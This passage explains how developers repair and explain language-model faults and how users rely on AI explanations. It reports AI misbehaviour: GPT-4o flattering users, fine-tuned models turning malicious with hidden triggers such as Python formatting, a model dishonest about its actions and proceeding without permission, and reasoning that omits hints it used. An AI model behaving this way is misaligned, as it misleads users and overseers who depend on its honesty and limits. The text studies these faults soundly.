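"So far" avoids suggesting that the answer is unknowable. "Trace in detail" allows for partial explanations, such as the finding that a reward signal may have encouraged flattery. An explainer could add that developers also lack a theory of why the training works as well as it does.

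Some faults in popular explanations are easy to correct. Journalists whose articles stop at next-token prediction can add a paragraph on reinforcement learning and tools. They can also check whether a product searches the web, and say which model version an experiment used, so that readers don't apply a 2023 result to a chatbot released in 2026.

Explainers can't easily get around secrecy about training data, but companies can end it by disclosing their data, as Olmo 3's developers have. The parrots paper warns of "documentation debt", in which a company collects so much text without recording what is in it that nobody can document it properly afterwards. Such a company has less to disclose than outsiders imagine. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover.

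Nobody has yet worked out how a model's weights produced lavish praise for a weak business plan, so a journalist could not explain it even with better writing and fuller disclosure. An accurate article would say that this is unknown.

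## Repairing a model without a full explanation of it

Developers can often repair a model without an internal explanation of the fault. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it lavishly praise bad ideas. Nobody could trace how the model's weights produced this praise, but OpenAI stopped most of it within about five days of starting to release the update. Without an internal explanation, developers need some other knowledge to make a repair, and that knowledge affects how sure they can be that the fault has gone.

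### Five days of flattery

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) shared a Reddit example in which a user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. The model called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the post's title, recommended spending $30,000 on it. OpenAI found that the update had other bad effects, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse.

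To make an update like this, OpenAI's developers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model and test that. The April update combined new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial by itself.

Changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose that training scores each reply for quality and for users' approval, and that approval counts for a share w of the total:

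score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

An honest reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Share for approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Suppose two changes each raise the share by 0.2. If developers tested them separately, both would look fine because the honest reply would still score higher. With both changes in place, training would favour flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has described only one of its changes as a new reward signal, but it believes that the changes together weakened the main signal.

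OpenAI's standard tests mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered deliberate misuse. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That was weak evidence, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, flattery will improve a model's results in both the trial and training.

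OpenAI also has experienced staff who try out each model by talking to it. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update because the trial had gone well, and later said this was "the wrong call". In a second post, Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake in the affair to be letting tests and trials overrule its testers' impressions. This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI did not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't judge how reliable a warning such doubts are.

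By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery quickly. Willison suspected that the company had removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI had not confirmed this. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This rollback required very little understanding. OpenAI needed to know that the trouble began with the update, and it needed the old weights. It did not need to know which change was responsible, or what happened inside the network when the model produced a compliment. But a rollback also undoes whatever was good about an update, and it can't remove a fault the older version already had. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the company describes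 the restored version only as "more balanced".

OpenAI's explanation of the cause changed within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it tentatively blamed the combination of changes instead, and said that users' clicks had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

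A more certain answer would have required more training. OpenAI could have remade the update several times, leaving out a different change each time, and compared the results. Because the changes may matter only in combination, a complete comparison requires a version of the model for every possible combination, including none, which means eight versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to restore the old model before investigating.

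OpenAI then promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if the metrics looked good. In January 2026 it described another way to find such faults. Where users' settings permit, OpenAI uses its models to search past conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, and to assess whether something ChatGPT did might be the reason. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but only after users have encountered them.

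### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI got further in explaining a more trivial fault. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The models were using the words in metaphors, which nobody found very alarming at the time.

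The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the developers found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response of any other kind:

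(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. The developers suspected the training, so they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to compare answers the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined.

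That still didn't explain the goblins in responses from ChatGPT's other personalities, because OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The developers therefore tracked how often the word appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the number of answers mentioning goblins rose from 2 to 4 in every hundred with the Nerdy prompt, it might rise from 2 to 4 in every ten thousand without it. Both kinds of answer depend on the same weights, so a habit that training rewards in one setting can spread to another.

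OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then use some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more likely still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

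This training explanation is much better supported than the one for flattery, because the developers compared answers to the same tasks and found a particular reward signal that scored the ones mentioning goblins higher. It is still not conclusive, because mentions would also have risen with and without the Nerdy prompt if something else in the training had rewarded them everywhere. The most direct test, which OpenAI's account does not include, would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins.

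Some readers objected that OpenAI's explanation also doesn't cover where the first goblins came from. A reward can only strengthen something the model already writes now and then, and OpenAI did not say why the model wrote about goblins rather than some other creature, or why the Nerdy reward scored them highly. One suggestion was that the models had picked up the word from a popular blog post that called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but people had apparently noticed the creatures in April 2025, months before that post. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit "may have started earlier" than GPT-5.1.

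If a reward signal is making a model mention goblins more often, developers can remove it without knowing why the first goblin appeared. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data that contained creature words.

These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anybody found the cause. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and employees noticed this as soon as they tried it in Codex. OpenAI therefore added an instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted in April, telling the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction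 was in a document that OpenAI had published with Codex's code. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* called the policy "weirdly emphatic".

OpenAI could write this instruction knowing only which words it wanted to avoid. The habit remained in the model's weights, and OpenAI joked about this by publishing a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free". An application developer who used the same model with a different system prompt would not have had the instruction either.

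### Three bugs in ordinary software

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three faults in the software that runs the models, not to the weights. To users, it could have looked like the same sort of problem as the flattery.

One fault, which began on 5 August, at first sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of the model's requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their next ones tended to go there too, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

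In another fault, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in the context, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's software considers only the most probable tokens, which it has to find across many chips. In 2024 different parts of the program were storing the probabilities with different precision. If one part stored 0.412 and 0.408 for the two leading tokens and another rounded both to 0.41, the two parts could rank the tokens differently, and the most probable one could be dropped. Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that this token was sometimes being dropped, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But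 the workaround had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong ones.

The engineers could write a short program that made this bug appear, and the same program gave correct results on a different kind of chip. They switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower. They could do this because people had written the code and Anthropic had a record of each change. They also knew what a correct result would be, since the most probable token is the one with the highest number. There is no similar calculation for how much a model should praise a business plan.

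Even so, the repairs took about a month from the first fault. The bug in the approximate method came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, and its privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. They never reproduced the approximate-method bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway as a precaution. So engineers sometimes repair ordinary software without a complete explanation too, though in this case they could read the code and eventually found the causes.

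### Retraining a malicious model

None of these repairs involved examining what the network computes. Researchers at OpenAI did examine this when they studied a fault they had produced on purpose. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of the model trained on bad advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

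To find out why, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a second network to break down the activity of one middle layer into 2.1 million features. They ran the normal model and the malicious versions on 44 test prompts and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in the malicious versions. They strengthened each of these features in the normal model to see whether it turned malicious, and weakened them in the malicious versions to see whether those versions improved. Ten features had especially strong effects. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active when a text quotes a morally questionable character, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story.

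This suggests why a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars could go on to suggest robbing a bank. During pretraining, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning can teach it to give bad advice by strengthening a character who would give such advice, and that character also behaves badly in other ways. The experiments that strengthened and weakened features support this account, although Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features relate to particular behaviours.

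Researchers can repair a model by weakening its toxic persona feature. They add a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations at every token while it runs, and leave its weights unchanged. This almost completely stopped the malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI calls the technique a "blunt instrument" because strong changes can also make replies incoherent or cut them short.

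OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, got better results from features that the bad training had weakened. One of them is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation, and it seems to be part of ChatGPT's usual helpful manner. When the researchers strengthened it again, malicious answers and incoherent answers each made up less than 1 per cent of the total in every misaligned model they tested.

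The repair that took the least effort was further fine-tuning, which didn't use the features. The model that had learned from insecure code gave malicious answers to 17.7 per cent of the test prompts. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, the figure was 0.1 per cent, from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent. Any developer who could retrain the model might have tried this without knowing that a toxic persona feature existed.

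Knowing about the feature was more useful for detecting the fault early. The researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Malicious answers became noticeable when a quarter of the health advice examples were bad, or three quarters of the code examples. But the toxic persona feature was more active when only 5 per cent were bad, while the ordinary test still showed nothing wrong. A developer who saw this could check the data before the model's behaviour changed.

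That warning depends on knowing which feature to watch, and the researchers had found it by studying models that were already malicious. They also tried ranking features by their activity on the training examples alone. The toxic persona feature ranked in the top 100, but they don't know whether anyone who had never seen the fault could have picked it out from the others.

Wang and colleagues also warn that their success with 120 examples applies only to this type of fault. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps of retraining. The model repaired with health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects without fully undoing the original training.

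Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a fault that survived much more retraining. They too trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards the model gave almost no malicious answers to the standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python, a format that resembled the insecure examples. Malicious answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41 per cent, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

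At that rate, a tester who asked 200 such questions would have a 44 per cent chance of seeing no malicious answer (0.9959²⁰⁰). A tester who didn't know that the bad examples were about code would probably not think to mention Python.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave malicious answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

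These experiments show how a training explanation can help a developer check a repair as well as make it. A developer who knows that the bad examples were about fish knows to ask the retrained model about fishing trips. The experiments don't show that every retrained model hides a similar fault, since the researchers planted these faults, and the general conversation they used for retraining may work less well than the secure code that Wang and colleagues used.

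### False statements about real people

Sometimes a person wants a developer to correct one false statement without changing anything else. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT had repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date, saying this was not possible. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but ChatGPT would then give no information about him.

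A clerk can correct a wrong date in an ordinary database by typing in the right one. Retraining a language model on the correct date might change its answer, but would also adjust weights the model uses for other things.

A second complaint followed in March 2025. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of this was false, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) quotes him as saying he was most scared that somebody might read the story and believe it.

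ChatGPT stopped telling this story once OpenAI had it search the web for people users asked about. noyb was not satisfied, because false information could remain in the model. It argued that nobody could be certain of erasing that information without retraining the entire model. In its complaint, noyb (2025) asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about him.

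noyb may be wrong about what there is to erase. The correct details suggest that the model had learned something about the man, but it doesn't follow that the murders were in its training data or that its weights held them as a fact. A model can make up a story on the spot, as Claude did when it wrote that the unknown Michael Batkin plays chess. If that is what happened here, even complete retraining would not guarantee the result noyb wants, because a new model could invent a different crime. Without an internal explanation of the reply, neither noyb nor OpenAI can say which it was.

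The man's complaint doesn't depend on the answer. The GDPR requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable step exists if nobody knows how to correct a single statement inside a model. noyb's lawyers argue that a system that can't produce accurate results about people should not be used to produce data about them. Both sides could agree on how the technology works and still disagree about who should bear the consequences of its limits.

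OpenAI also introduced a form for people who want their personal data removed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, the form would limit the damage but not solve the problem.

Neither complaint seems to have led to a published decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority was the only one in Europe to have reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and that the Court of Rome annulled the resulting €15 million fine on 18 March 2026. The court had not yet published its reasons. Some pending cases may have passed to the Irish authority, because OpenAI now has a company in Dublin. In its Norwegian complaint, noyb argues against the Irish authority taking over, saying that the Dublin office mostly does sales and that OpenAI makes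 decisions about the model in the United States.

Regulators have had quicker results when they asked for changes that OpenAI knew how to make. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, the company added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training, none of which required correcting the model's weights.

### What each kind of repair requires

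The four main ways to change a model's behaviour need different knowledge, and each can leave something behind:

| Repair | Knowledge it needs | How to check it | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | That the fault began with a particular update | Compare the restored version with the faulty one | Older faults, and a cause that may return in the next update |
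| Instruction in the system prompt | What the unwanted behaviour looks like | Send many requests with and without the instruction | The habit in the weights |
| Retraining | Examples of better behaviour, and preferably the data or reward signal that caused the fault | Test new requests, including some that resemble the bad training data | The behaviour under unusual conditions |
| Internal change | Which features affect the behaviour | Strengthen and weaken the features, and test the model's other abilities | Other causes of the same behaviour |

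Developers often combine these methods. On the Sunday night, OpenAI used an instruction to reduce ChatGPT's flattery because a rollback would take another day. It added another to Codex because GPT-5.5 already had the goblin habit and the better training data would help only later models. An instruction is quick to write and easy to withdraw, so it is a good temporary measure even when a company knows the cause of the problem.

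The table also suggests where an internal explanation would help most. OpenAI didn't need one to bring back an old model or stop rewarding goblins. An explanation would be much more useful to somebody who has to show that a fault is completely gone, such as a developer who has retrained a malicious model and wants to know whether Python or fishing trips will make it malicious again. At present, such a developer mostly has to guess which conditions to test. The toxic persona feature offers a second kind of check, but only on the behaviour it affects.

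Companies have started to report faults before they can explain them. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 for publishing reports of misbehaviour sooner, whether or not the company has "fully explained or mitigated" what happened. Earlier reports let outsiders look for the same fault in other models and make it harder for a company to use the lack of an explanation as a reason for silence.

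A company can also decide not to release a model. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without the user's permission. A company can withhold a model without knowing why it got worse, but only if it notices the fault before release. In 2025, the only sign OpenAI had of GPT-4o's flattery before release was that a few testers felt something was slightly off.

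## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right answers

Users can only decide whether to act on each answer a chatbot gives, since they can't retrain the model or restore an older version. Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and some researchers have argued that reasons should help people catch mistakes. In most experiments, though, reasons have made people accept more answers without making them much better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

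### Trusting more and judging better

Trust is an attitude, which people can rate on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is behaviour. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still copy its answer because a report is due in ten minutes. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They have to measure these separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. If a question has only two possible answers, then

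share of decisions that are right = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r is the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, and a wary user accepts 70 per cent of its right answers and rejects 90 per cent of its wrong ones. The user then decides correctly 74 per cent of the time. If persuasive explanations led this user to accept every answer, the user would decide correctly 80 per cent of the time but catch none of the chatbot's mistakes.

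### Reasons for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from an assistant called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the replies were wrong. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added a paragraph of reasons, links to sources, or both.

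| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without reasons, people accepted most of the wrong answers, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants got right. Reasons raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so people relied on the answers more appropriately.

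Some participants did read the explanations critically. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so part of the difference may be due to the questions.

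The sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent of the time for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway. The sources in this study were also all real and relevant, which a chatbot's sources sometimes aren't.

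The best kind of reply also depends on how accurate the assistant is. Half of Theta's answers were right, and the table implies that people decided correctly 52.6 per cent of the time when replies gave only sources and 51.5 per cent when they also gave reasons. If 90 per cent of its answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 69.2 and 74.2 per cent. A company with an accurate chatbot could therefore improve its users' average results by adding persuasive reasons, but users would find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

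### Used cars and exam questions

Newer models have not changed the pattern much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which agreed with three car experts 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw the model's reasons. Seeing the reasons raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong verdicts fell from 40 to 37.7 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

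Because most verdicts were right, the reasons improved people's decisions overall. But even the best-performing group decided correctly only 66.9 per cent of the time, and its members would have done better, on average, by accepting every verdict.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further verdicts from the same model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. These participants rejected 35.8 per cent of the wrong overall verdicts, compared with 41.9 per cent among participants without the extra information. They took agreement between the two further verdicts as a sign that the overall verdict was right, and made no use of disagreement. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the other two agreed. Agreement may be informative outside the experiment, so relying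 on it was not foolish, but participants could not tell from the display whether it was.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The participants could follow an argument but probably couldn't check the answer. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

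| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation of why it is right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Showing people arguments on both sides protected them best from wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, so the difference between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support that for the full reasoning, which didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers.

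Larger reviews also give little reason to expect explanations to help much. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. In another analysis they cite, AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

### Evidence that people can open

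Explanations may do less harm when people can check them without leaving the page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could use its verdict or do more research, with two documents of evidence available in the same window.

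Explanations did not detectably change how often people used the verdicts. Across all groups, people used 73.4 per cent of the right verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones. This gap is much wider than in the other experiments, though choosing to do more research is easier than declaring an answer wrong. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. When Kim and colleagues offered links to outside websites, most people ignored all of them.

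Even here, explanations may have made people less likely to check the evidence. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that saw one. Some apparently used the explanation as a summary instead of reading the documents. Their decisions were no worse, but the documents were short and the explanations quoted from them. People would find it harder to notice a chatbot quoting selectively from a 90-page report.

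Warren and colleagues also asked how much participants trusted the system. Those who trusted it more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). How trust relates to reliance is unclear. Across all participants, those with more trust accepted more verdicts (a correlation of 0.43), yet the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. These results are unlikely to all be correct, because the groups accepted similar numbers of verdicts and reported similar trust.

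Other experiments also favour explanations that lead to something people can inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window with the steps and results behind a chatbot's claims about data. With these citations, people judged right claims more accurate and wrong claims less accurate than they did with no explanation. Showing people the computer code worked less well for wrong claims, presumably because code is harder to read. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering experiment, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12 per cent.

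### Feeling better informed

An explanation can also make people more confident in their own judgement without improving it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told people that an AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. People answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. They were right 37 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after reading the explanation. Their confidence rose over the course of the task.

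The illusion of explanatory depth, which makes people overrate their grasp of zips and of ChatGPT, also affects explanations of AI. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this before chatbots were common, using a model that estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. A standard method called SHAP calculated how much each fact about a borrower moved the estimate up or down from the average risk of 32 per cent. Having three or more dependants, for example, lowered one applicant's estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants saw 16 applications in a table, with red shading for facts that raised the risk and blue for facts that lowered it.

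The researchers then had participants describe how the model worked and predict its output in eight new cases. The 40 supervised participants got 2.85 predictions right on average, and the 107 online participants got 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86. The online group rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations, 4.75 afterwards, and 3.64 once they had seen their test results. By the end, 63 per cent of the supervised group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

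These explanations came from calculations on the model itself, unlike the reasons a chatbot gives. People still couldn't combine accurate explanations of single cases into an understanding of the whole model. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations first, so the experiment can't show how much they learned from them.

Chatbots can have a similar effect on people's understanding of other subjects. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, had 102 university students explain four things, including how zips work. One group first asked a version of ChatGPT, which returned texts the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same texts on a screen, and a third got no help. The students rated how well they could explain each thing on a seven-point scale, then wrote an explanation and rated it. Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than in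 the group that read the same texts and 0.90 points more than in the group that got no help.

The chatbot group also wrote shorter and less accurate explanations than the group that only read the texts, according to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment. The readers didn't know where their texts came from, so the difference could be due to chatting or to knowing that ChatGPT had supplied the answer.

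### The model as its own explainer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three ways an explanation can be good. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it clear and convincing, and useful if it helps them do what they want. It can be useful without being faithful. For example, if a chatbot says that a number is divisible by 9 because its digits add up to 27, the user can check the sum even if the model reached its answer another way.

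Users often assume that a plausible explanation is faithful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed.

Palod and colleagues' experiment shows that people's impressions of an explanation depend little on its faithfulness. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, explained why R1's answers were right, though it had no part in producing them. Participants said that 83 per cent of these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, but they said so of only 56.5 per cent of R1's own reasoning.

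In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that no self-explanation reports the process that produced an answer. A true report would have to draw on the weights, the training data or the network's activity when it produced the answer. Sarkar says the model can't access any of these, so it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect them. Two New York lawyers found that they couldn't rely on ChatGPT to check its own answers. It had given them court cases that didn't exist, and when they asked it to verify one, it replied that it "is a real case".

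Sarkar is right that a self-explanation is ordinary output with no special authority, as Claude's false account of carrying the 1 illustrates, but "impossible" is too strong. Attention layers can reuse earlier calculations, as they do when Haiku plans a rhyme, so some information about how the network produced an answer is still available when it writes the explanation. Experiments can test whether the model uses this information.

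In October 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude could detect changes to its own internal activity. They recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to Claude's network during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether Claude detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The added activity would make any model more likely to write about capital letters, so it is more telling that Claude sometimes reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about the concept.

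This is evidence of some access to internal states, but the access was unreliable, and the researchers had created the state artificially. It doesn't show that Claude can report why it praised a business plan. Training alone is also unlikely to make such reports accurate, because developers can reward a true account only if they have another way of knowing what happened.

Models can also be wrong about why their actions work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for software and explain their choices. In one task, where the causes of success were hard to observe, the models' choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In another, where the causes were easier to observe, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the choices succeeded. The explanations were equally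 coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from their coherence which kind of failure to expect.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The text a reasoning model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But it may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that, say, a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the remark probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence. Because they know what they changed, they don't need to look inside the network.

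*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with several kinds of hint, including some that would have been improper to use. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used 25 per cent of the time, and R1 did so 39 per cent. The two results for R1 suggest that the rate depends heavily on the hint.

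*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles that found an even larger difference within one model. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A user who saw R1 discuss a misleading hint could easily and wrongly conclude that it always mentions the hints it is given.

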